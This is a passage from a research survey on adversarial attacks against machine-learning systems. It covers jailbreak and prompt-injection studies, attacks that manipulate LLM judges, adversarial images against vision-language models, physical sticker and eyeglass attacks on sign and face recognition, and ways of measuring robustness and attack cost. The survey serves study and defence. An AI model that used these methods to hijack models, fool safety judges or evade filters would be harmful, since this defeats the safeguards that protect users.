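Public competitions bring in attackers that developers did not select. Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model. By contrast, about 6,000 public attempts on another AI assistant all failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that training makes attacks much harder, but warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. The failures show only that similar attempts rarely work.

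### Judging whether a jailbreak worked

Researchers can often easily check whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by looking at whether the model sent an email the attacker wanted. Checking a jailbreak requires deciding whether the answer is harmful. Most researchers leave this decision to simple rules or another language model, and the choice of method can reverse the results.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven small open models. A simple text rule counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was very short, and as a successful attack otherwise. A language model, Phi-4, also labeled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

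| Model | Success by text rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model according to the text rule but the least vulnerable when only fully harmful answers counted. Much of the difference arose because the rule recognized refusals written with straight apostrophes but not with curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successful attacks. Counting them as refusals lowers the model's attack success rate from 40.8% to about 21%. The rule can also miss successful attacks, because it counts an answer that begins with a refusal as a refusal even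 if the answer then helps the attacker.

Phi-4's verdicts are uncertain too. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated them against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. Phi-4 also judged its own answers as well as the other models', and the decision to count partly harmful answers was made after Niloy and Rahaman had seen the results. The differences in the last column are small, since 0.4% is one answer out of 250 and 2.8% is seven.

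Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) count a refusal followed by some unsafe help as a successful attack. They count a lack of response as resistance, but also analyse it separately as a failure, because a model that doesn't respond is of no use to ordinary users.

Errors by the judge matter most when successful attacks are rare. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge recognizes and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

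s·p + f·(1 − p)

With s = 90% and f = 5%, a model with a true rate of 1% gets a measured rate of 5.9%, and one with a true rate of 2% gets 6.7%. The measured rates are almost the same even though the second model is twice as vulnerable.

Attackers can also target language models that judge other models' answers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested two kinds of attack. Some gave the judge a direct command, while others changed the content of the answer to influence the verdict. Up to 73.8% of attacks succeeded against Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. A majority vote among seven different models reduced the success rate to 19.3%.

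Rando and colleagues also point out that a defence can get a near-perfect score without being effective if it uses a filter that resembles the judge, because both may miss the same harmful answers. Human judges do not fully solve this problem, since people without specialist knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

### Altered images as a way to attack language models

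If a model reads images, attackers can alter pixels as well as text. With access to the model's parameters, they can use gradients to adjust the pixels and make a forbidden answer more likely, as in an attack on a classifier. The image only has to look normal if a person will see it.

Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes an attack that Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia of Florida International University carried out with altered images. The images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers from BLIP-2, the model they tested. In one case, a slightly altered picture of a traffic light led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. The article does not give the original rate, so the doubling does not show how often the attack worked. The researchers warn more about small or lightly protected models than about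 the leading commercial ones.

Other attacks aim to make a model misread the picture. Wizwand's *Black-box Adversarial Attack on Claude thinking 4.0*, a web page that collects published results, lists several methods that prepare images on other models before trying them on Claude. Success ranged from 2% to 27% by the page's most generous measure, which is based on keywords in the model's answer. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that success rates against the same model can vary more than tenfold depending on the attack. The later attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded far more often against the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, although differences in scoring and in the permitted changes could explain part of the gap.

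### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of a natural limit on the attacker. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original, or the correct label may change too. But instructions for building a bomb are forbidden whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak does not need to resemble any original. If F is the set of forbidden outputs, the worst-case question becomes whether

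there is any input z with h(z) in F

This question has a yes or no answer, so the answer is the same for a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails only after months of attacks, unless the threat model also limits the attacker's attempts or resources.

Even defining a forbidden output is difficult. A model asked to repeat a harmful text may produce forbidden words without telling the attacker anything new. Attackers who can download a model can also retrain it or remove parts of it. An attacker would gain nothing by retraining an image classifier to fail, but could get dangerous information from a retrained language model. Rando and colleagues see little hope for defences with a firm theoretical basis without a precise goal or a limited set of inputs.

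Some researchers might say that the problems only look harder because the field has moved from artificial tasks to real security. Researchers could define simpler jailbreak problems, for example by letting the attacker add only a short text of fixed length, but they have largely chosen not to. This shift explains why progress is harder to measure, but it does not show that defences are improving.

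Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. A classifier must label pictures of guacamole correctly and never give that label to a picture of a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some defences check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. Similar detectors for images failed under adaptive attack, and researchers have already bypassed some of those for language models.

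Companies may also decide that layers of filters are good enough if the filters make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that complicated and secret defences prevent outsiders from testing them properly. Anthropic's browser results show how much additional safeguards can help, but the company ran those tests itself.

The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be generally true, but say that the improvement is mostly in average-case vulnerability and worst-case security has barely improved. The 2026 prompt-injection results do not fully settle the dispute. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is progress against an attacker who gets 15 attempts with known methods, and it makes the paper's title look too strong. But it doesn't show how the newer model would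 do against a skilled attacker with unlimited attempts.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to advance scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration of harm can be enough for studying a security risk, but advancing scientific understanding requires a precisely defined problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues for splitting the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure.

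*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes tests in which a model has to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controls. In one version, the attacker wins if the model answers 42 instead of solving the problem. Anyone can check the result without a judge, although a model that passes this test could still fail against a different kind of attack.

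## Physical trials and attacks on systems in use

In a digital experiment, the attacker can set every pixel of the image that a network receives. Outside the laboratory, an attacker may control only an object, such as a road sign or a pair of glasses, and usually cannot choose the lighting, distance or angle at which a camera records it. Researchers have been testing attacks under such conditions since 2016. There is much less evidence about how criminals attack the filters and detectors that companies run.

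### Eyeglass frames against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first attacked face-recognition networks digitally, with full access to them. When they could alter the whole face, every attack succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 steps per pixel. Such a pattern is too faint to use in a physical disguise, because printing and scanning a pattern changed it by an average of 22.9 steps per pixel.

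The researchers therefore confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. Their software searched for one pattern that worked on many photographs of the wearer, so that it would still work if the wearer's pose changed slightly. It also favoured gradual colour changes, which cameras capture more accurately, and colours the printer could reproduce. Each printed pattern cost about $0.22.

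Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded in at least 97% of photographs in five of six trials. In the other trial, the standard frames never worked. The wearer was the only one of the ten people who had worn glasses in the training photographs, so the network may have associated glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, worked for him 80% of the time.

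Impersonating a particular person was less reliable:

| Person impersonated | People the network knew | Success rate | Success rate with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| A male colleague (by a woman) | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0.00% |
| John Malkovich | 143 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0.00% |
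| Carson Daly | 143 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

A system that accepts only confident matches would have stopped two of the six impersonations completely. The trial had three wearers and six targets, so it shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would work for other people or in changing light.

### Distance, angle and repeated frames

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that most physical attacks on road signs fail because a camera in a moving car sees each sign from many distances. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate full-size signs a few metres away. They ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector, which finds and labels objects in a scene.

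At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with a repeated-step attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%. The attack had almost no effect at that distance because the camera could no longer pick up the perturbation's fine pattern. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would misread it only over a short stretch of road and would read it correctly in most video frames.

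Lu and colleagues' data support their conclusion less firmly than their title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Distance could also help the attacker. The researchers printed other signs altered with a single-step attack on a separate network that only classified signs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 70% as many of these as unaltered signs, but at 1.5 metres it detected only 23% as many. Attacks on the separate network produced coarser patterns, which are probably easier to see from a distance.

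Lu and colleagues had used attacks designed for a single view, and they left open whether an attacker could find a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found such patterns by including the viewing conditions in the search:

max over x′ of E over t from T [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

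Here t is one view of the object, with a particular distance, rotation, lighting and camera noise, and T is the distribution of such views. The term d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for this difference. At each step, the software draws a new batch of random views and follows the average gradient.

In the worst-case formula given earlier, the attacker chooses the change after the original is drawn at random. In this formula, the attacker must choose it before the viewing conditions are drawn, so the change has to work on average across them. Random viewing conditions therefore protect a system only if the attacker cannot predict their range.

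Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. It had correctly identified ordinary prints of both objects every time. An attack generally needs a larger change to work from a wider range of views.

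An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change has more freedom. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker designed to work in any scene. When the researchers put it on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Defences against small perturbations may not stop a patch, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker can also leave the scene alone and alter the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a sticker with small dots on the camera.

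### Stickers on stop signs

The best-known physical attack uses black and white stickers that look like graffiti. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed the stickers with full access to a classifier they had trained on American road signs. They optimized them over real photographs from different distances and angles and over simulated changes, with a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

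The classifier labeled the stop sign a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 fixed positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away. Stickers that spelled out words worked from only ten positions. The researchers then filmed the first sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The classifier made the intended error in 84.8% of these frames. Against a second classifier, stickers of the same kind as those on the first sign succeeded from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of frames.

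Having the car take a majority vote over several frames would not have protected these classifiers. Such a vote corrects an attack that works in a minority of frames, as Lu and colleagues expected, but it makes an attack that works in 85% of frames more reliable.

In the drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues still cut the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With rougher, partly random cropping, the rate of intended errors fell to about 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. Lu's team objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that these signs did not fool detectors. Two months later, however, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves fooled two standard detectors, also with physical objects, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), although the changes had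 to be large.

### Tests on commercial cars

These experiments all used research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. But one success does not show how many cars are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a security conference in February 2025.

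They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. For each attack, they used two public models to compute stickers and tried them on every sign the cars could recognise, which gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

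Two combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never did. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and one of them used Eykholt and colleagues' attack. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models the attacks were not designed for. One of the three attacks had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

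Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, although ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for only about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to fake one. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attack works at the i-th moment when the car could detect a sign. If the moments are independent, then

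P(hide a real sign) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

P(show a fake sign) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With ten such moments, an attack that works 85% of the time at each one hides the sign at all ten on only about 20% of approaches. A fake sign that fools the car 20% of the time at each moment appears at least once on 89% of approaches. The real difference would be smaller because successive frames look alike. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

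Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the car that the attacks fooled did remember signs, and every attack failed on the one car that did not. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The test was static in the sense used earlier, because the stickers came from public models and the team did not redesign them for each car. An attacker who could watch the display and revise the stickers might do better. The team tried only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate does not apply to fake signs.

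A sign missing from the dashboard also does not necessarily cause an accident, because the driver or the brakes may still respond. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulates patch attacks on OpenPilot, a widely used driver-assistance system, and includes both responses. The researchers used simulation because crash tests on real roads would be dangerous.

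Emergency braking may not help against an attacker who wants the car to drive normally to the wrong place. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies this goal with a small model car that follows another vehicle carrying a phone on its rear. The phone displays adversarial patches and, unlike a printed sticker, can show a new pattern as the distance changes.

### Phishing, spam and malware

Researchers played the attacker in all of these trials. Lists of real attacks also include many demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

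Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example of the kind studied in laboratories. To look for unreported attacks, they examined data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to review by hand.

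The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. Criminals made the pages, but many may not have been trying to fool the detector. A phisher who imitates a newly popular website produces an unfamiliar page whether or not a detector exists. Such a page is harmful, but for the detector it is closer to benign shift than to an adversarial example.

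Some of the other pages did use evasion tricks. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, these tricks took little effort and were decades old, and there was no evidence that attackers had used gradients to create any of them. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages on the *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website so that others can check this judgement.

Facebook's spam detector shows why fooling a single model may not be enough to get past a system in use. Its four layers mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many inputs. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may get no useful feedback and may not even know that a model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues report that few malicious actions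 get past the whole system and that those few require great effort. One member of the team worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which gave them unusual access but also makes this partly a company's account of its own defences.

For malware, the evidence again comes from researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a detector in commercial use. The attack uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, then tests many of them and keeps the best. The researchers accept that a real attacker might instead use fuzzing, and they assume that such an attacker would follow the same strategy but pick changes at random.

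Network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of break-ins in network traffic, are another common target in research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on them are impractical because outsiders cannot see the model or send it test queries, and because the features it measures depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. The paper also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not add an independent search.

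### Prompt injections on the web

Prompt injection is easier to observe than most attacks because the attacker often has to publish the injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports confirmed examples on thousands of web pages, across many hosts and all three data sources searched. Most followed a few templates, and the rest were rare variants.

The number of pages measures attempts rather than harm, because a planted prompt does damage only if a model reads it, follows it and can do something the attacker wants. In the benchmarks described earlier, the chance that a model follows such text varied enormously with the model, the task and the number of attempts.

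The templates suggest that many of the people who plant these prompts copy wording instead of designing an attack for a particular model. The phishing pages likewise used familiar tricks. Someone may still have computed the original wording, because one person can optimize a prompt and thousands can reuse it, as with the universal triggers of 2019. Copied prompts are closer to a static test than to an adaptive attack, so a model that ignores them may still follow a prompt written for it.

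### What an attack costs

Real attackers have little reason to compute gradients if easier methods work. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers measure an attacker's effort badly, usually by counting queries. They examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so an attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm.

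Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the main expense in an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them, rather than the optimization.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that familiar tricks cost $1 per phishing page and get one page in 20 past a filter, or $20 per success. A tool that computes better pages gets half of them through at the same price per page, or $2 per success, but costs $50,000 to build. The tool saves money only after about 2,800 successful pages, so a small operation would keep using the tricks, while a large one might build the tool. If someone released the tool for free, even a small operation would switch. The absence of gradient attacks in 2022 could therefore reflect prices at the time, and attackers may not keep avoiding them.

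Few researchers study these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning and three gave any cost in dollars. None of the cost measurements included people's time.

Practitioners seem to worry less about adversarial examples than researchers do. At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of people who work with machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues summarize the respondents' answer to whether they secure their systems as "Why do so?" Several people from industry at the seminar said that real attackers guess. These remarks are better evidence of practitioners' priorities than of how often attacks happen, because a company that does not look for attacks is unlikely to find them.

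### Attacks that nobody records

Field evidence is strongest for the claim that simple methods still work against some modern detectors. It is much weaker on whether more sophisticated attacks also occur, because defenders are more likely to notice crude ones. Suppose 1,000 attacks get past a company's filter, 900 of them crude and 100 gradient-based. If the company later discovers 20% of the crude attacks but only 1% of the gradient-based ones, its records will contain 180 crude attacks and one gradient-based attack. Gradient-based attacks would make up 10% of the successful attacks but about 0.6% of the recorded ones.

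The phishing data may have a bias of this kind. The sample consisted of pages that the detector was uncertain about. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that a fraudulent page was harmless, so the page would not have reached the experts through this route. Public databases have a different gap, since they can include only failures that someone has noticed and reported.

Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for research on forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after an attack. Such methods will be hard to develop, because random search and a gradient can lead to the same altered file, and an investigator who has only that file could not tell which method the attacker used.

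## Definitions proposed for systems that face attackers

An attacker who guesses at random can find the same altered input as one who computes gradients, and the input does the same damage. The two attackers differ in how long they have to search, which neither average-case nor worst-case accuracy measures.

Suppose an online service uses a filter to block a forbidden message. People can reword the message in countless ways that keep its meaning, and the filter lets through one in 10,000 random variants. Its average-case accuracy on these variants is 99.99%, but its worst-case accuracy on the message is zero because some variants get through.

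An attacker who knows nothing about the filter can simply submit random variants. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

At a tenth of a cent per try, this attack costs $10. A hundred tries cost ten cents and succeed 1% of the time, while 50,000 tries cost $50 and succeed more than 99% of the time. Whether this filter counts as robust depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several.

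### Rules based on real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences assumed constraints that no real attacker faces. The attacker is given a random photograph and may change each pixel only slightly. More than fifty papers used such constraints, often citing security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that people cannot see, and found none.

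They count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, whether or not it resembles some original, and want researchers to justify their threat model with at least one real system. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of permitted actions:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given original with changes nobody can see | None found |
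| A given original with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks ordinary to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Any input with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes. The attacker in the filter example needs an input with the required content. If Z is the set of all inputs that carry the forbidden message, the attacker wants

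some z in Z that the filter lets through

Gilmer and colleagues want the rules to include the number of tries an attacker gets, which matters, unlike the number of changed words. If the service closes an account after one blocked message, the attacker has a 0.01% chance per account of getting a random variant past the filter. With unlimited tries, the attacker can get one through for about $10.

Realistic rules also allow attacks that don't use machine learning. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes less skill than computing adversarial stickers and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

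Gilmer and colleagues showed how much the rules for the attacker matter by testing the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under its own limit on pixel changes. When the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random position and angle and needed a median of six tries to fool the classifier.

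The main difficulty with this approach is measuring robustness under realistic rules. No formula can determine whether a reworded message keeps its meaning or whether a disguise looks suspicious. The pixel limit became popular partly because anyone can check it. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and suggest a practical substitute, in which researchers list several families of changes that keep the content, train a defence on some and test it on the rest. This tests the defence on unfamiliar changes, but the test is static unless the attacker can also search within each family.

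Rules based on current attackers can go out of date. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless praise an early spam filter built to catch deliberately misspelled words. The filter stopped an attack that spammers were using at the time, though it could not stop every possible attack.

### How common attackers have to be

Under the usual rules, an attacker can also succeed by submitting unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on clean inputs make this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide network misclassified 4.8% of clean images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training. An attacker submitting these images at random would need about 21 tries on average against the undefended network and about eight against the defended one.

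Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his four co-authors about what this implies. They expected a classifier that errs on a larger part of the input space to be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the amount of error is usually irrelevant to security. He thought it mattered more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by different models. His single-step gradient attack tries only one point near each image, a tiny part of the space, but that point is nearly always an error on an undefended network.

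To compare the two views using the filter example, suppose two filters each err on one variant in 10,000. One filter's errors follow no pattern, while the other lets through exactly those variants that end in a certain phrase. Someone who guesses blindly has the same chance against either filter, but someone who learns the phrase can beat the second on the first try, for a tenth of a cent. The error rate therefore determines the cost of a blind attack, but how much an informed attacker can save depends on the pattern of errors.

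Goodfellow also suggested weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers appear. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · accuracy under attack

A defence that loses some clean accuracy but gains accuracy under attack is worthwhile if q exceeds

loss / (loss + gain)

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a particular defence was better than none only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. The threshold is about 15% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which lost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gained about 46 under attack. It is about 7% for the 2024 record model, compared with the best ordinary network.

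These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Losing an important email is worse than receiving one piece of spam, while a single malicious file can do more harm than thousands of false alarms. Attackers also respond to the defence, so q may rise if a system is easy to exploit. Still, the calculation shows why a defence can suit a spam filter but not a photo album.

### Tolerating a small share of bad changes

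Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a definition between the average and the worst case. It requires a model to be right on most permitted changes to an input instead of all of them. The developer chooses a probability distribution over the changes and a tolerance ρ, and an input counts as a failure only if the model errs on more than a share ρ of its changes:

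Risk_ρ(h) = Pr over x from D [ Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ c(x) ] > ρ ]

The example filter errs on 0.01% of the message's variants, so it passes with a tolerance of 1% and fails only if the tolerance is below 0.01%. Robey and colleagues' probabilistic accuracy for this message is therefore either 100% or zero, depending on the tolerance the developer picks.

Robey and colleagues argue for ignoring rare errors because a few bad changes may cause most of the harm that adversarial training does to clean accuracy. Control engineers make a similar choice when they require a system to work with high probability instead of under every conceivable disturbance. Robey and colleagues also analysed a high-dimensional task in which the probabilistic requirement does not reduce clean accuracy, although the worst-case requirement does. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat all the alternatives they tried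 by six percentage points when the goal was to resist 99% of the changes within a pixel limit, and it needed much less computing than adversarial training.

They also say that learning under their definition needs no more data than ordinary learning, but the earlier result of Raman and colleagues on proper learning shows that this can't be true for every set of classifiers.

For security, however, the rare errors matter because an attacker will search for them. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume. In the linear example used earlier, fewer than one random change in 100 million moved the score by 0.1, but an attacker could move it by 0.96. If a move of 0.1 were enough to change the label, the model would count as robust with a tolerance of one in 100 million and still fail against every attack.

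Raman and colleagues describe the attacker in this definition as lazy, meaning that it picks one permitted change at random and submits it without checking whether it works. Some real attackers are not much better informed, and the definition gives a useful guarantee against them. If a model errs on at most a fraction ρ of the changes, k random tries succeed with probability at most kρ. Keeping that probability below 1% over 10,000 tries requires a ρ of about one in a million. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about three million random variants without a single error. The guarantee also holds only for attackers who draw their changes from the developer's distribution. An attacker who prefers rare words or unusual spellings may find errors much more often.

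### Average-case measures where nobody attacks

Average-case measures remain the right choice for the many systems that face no attacker. Suppose the forbidden message is a confidential text that employees sometimes send by mistake, without choosing their wording to get past the filter. If they send 10,000 versions in a year and these resemble the random variants, about one will get through, which is what the company needs to know. Worst-case accuracy is still zero, even though the filter works well.

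Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, make a more general case for measuring the share of nearby inputs on which a model keeps its answer:

p(x) = Pr over noise [ h(x + noise) = h(x) ]

Han and colleagues compare two inputs that both have an error nearby. The model correctly labels 99% of the neighbouring inputs around the first, but only 1% around the second. Both fail a worst-case test, even though random noise will rarely cause an error for the first and nearly always will for the second. Measuring this share, p(x), helps developers find the weakest inputs in a dataset. Han and colleagues also found that ordinary models resist noise much better for some classes than for others.

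Like the prediction-change definition, this measure can give a good score to a model that is consistently wrong. Estimating the measure can also take a lot of computing. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image for a stable estimate. They developed a formula that approximates the result from the slope of the network's scores.

Han and colleagues recommend the measure for understanding and debugging models, and worst-case robustness for security. They acknowledge that the difficulty of finding an error depends on the search method as well as on how many errors there are. A high p(x) is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who uses gradients would struggle to find one. A system may also need a different measure when its use changes, for example if a company starts using its filter for accidental leaks to stop employees who leak on purpose.

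### The cost of an attack

Computer security has long measured the strength of a lock or a code by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They object that an attack success rate within a fixed number of queries gives the same score to a model that complies at once and one that complies only on the tenth attempt. It also counts a query that needs a hundred runs of the model the same as one that needs a single run.

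They measure effort in arithmetic operations. A run of a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For each number of steps k, they calculate two quantities:

R(k) = share of attacks that succeed within k steps

C(k) = average computing used by then, if attackers stop as soon as they succeed

Plotting R(k) against C(k) gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the compute needed to reach 50% risk, the smallest C(k) for which R(k) is at least 50%.

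The same calculation can be done in dollars for the example filter. An attacker needs about 6,930 random tries for a 50% chance of success. Many attackers would succeed earlier and stop, so the average number of tries is 5,000 and the cost at 50% risk is $5. This figure is more useful to the operator than either 99.99% or zero, because it shows that random guessing is unprofitable if getting the message through is worth $1 but profitable if it is worth $100.

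Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten open language models with three methods. The gradient method adds a string of tokens to the request and searches for tokens that work better. In the rewriting method, a second language model revises the request after each refusal. The template method disguises the request in one of eight familiar ways, such as by framing it as a role-play. For some of the models, the table gives the computing needed to reach 50% risk on one set of 200 forbidden requests, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

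| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

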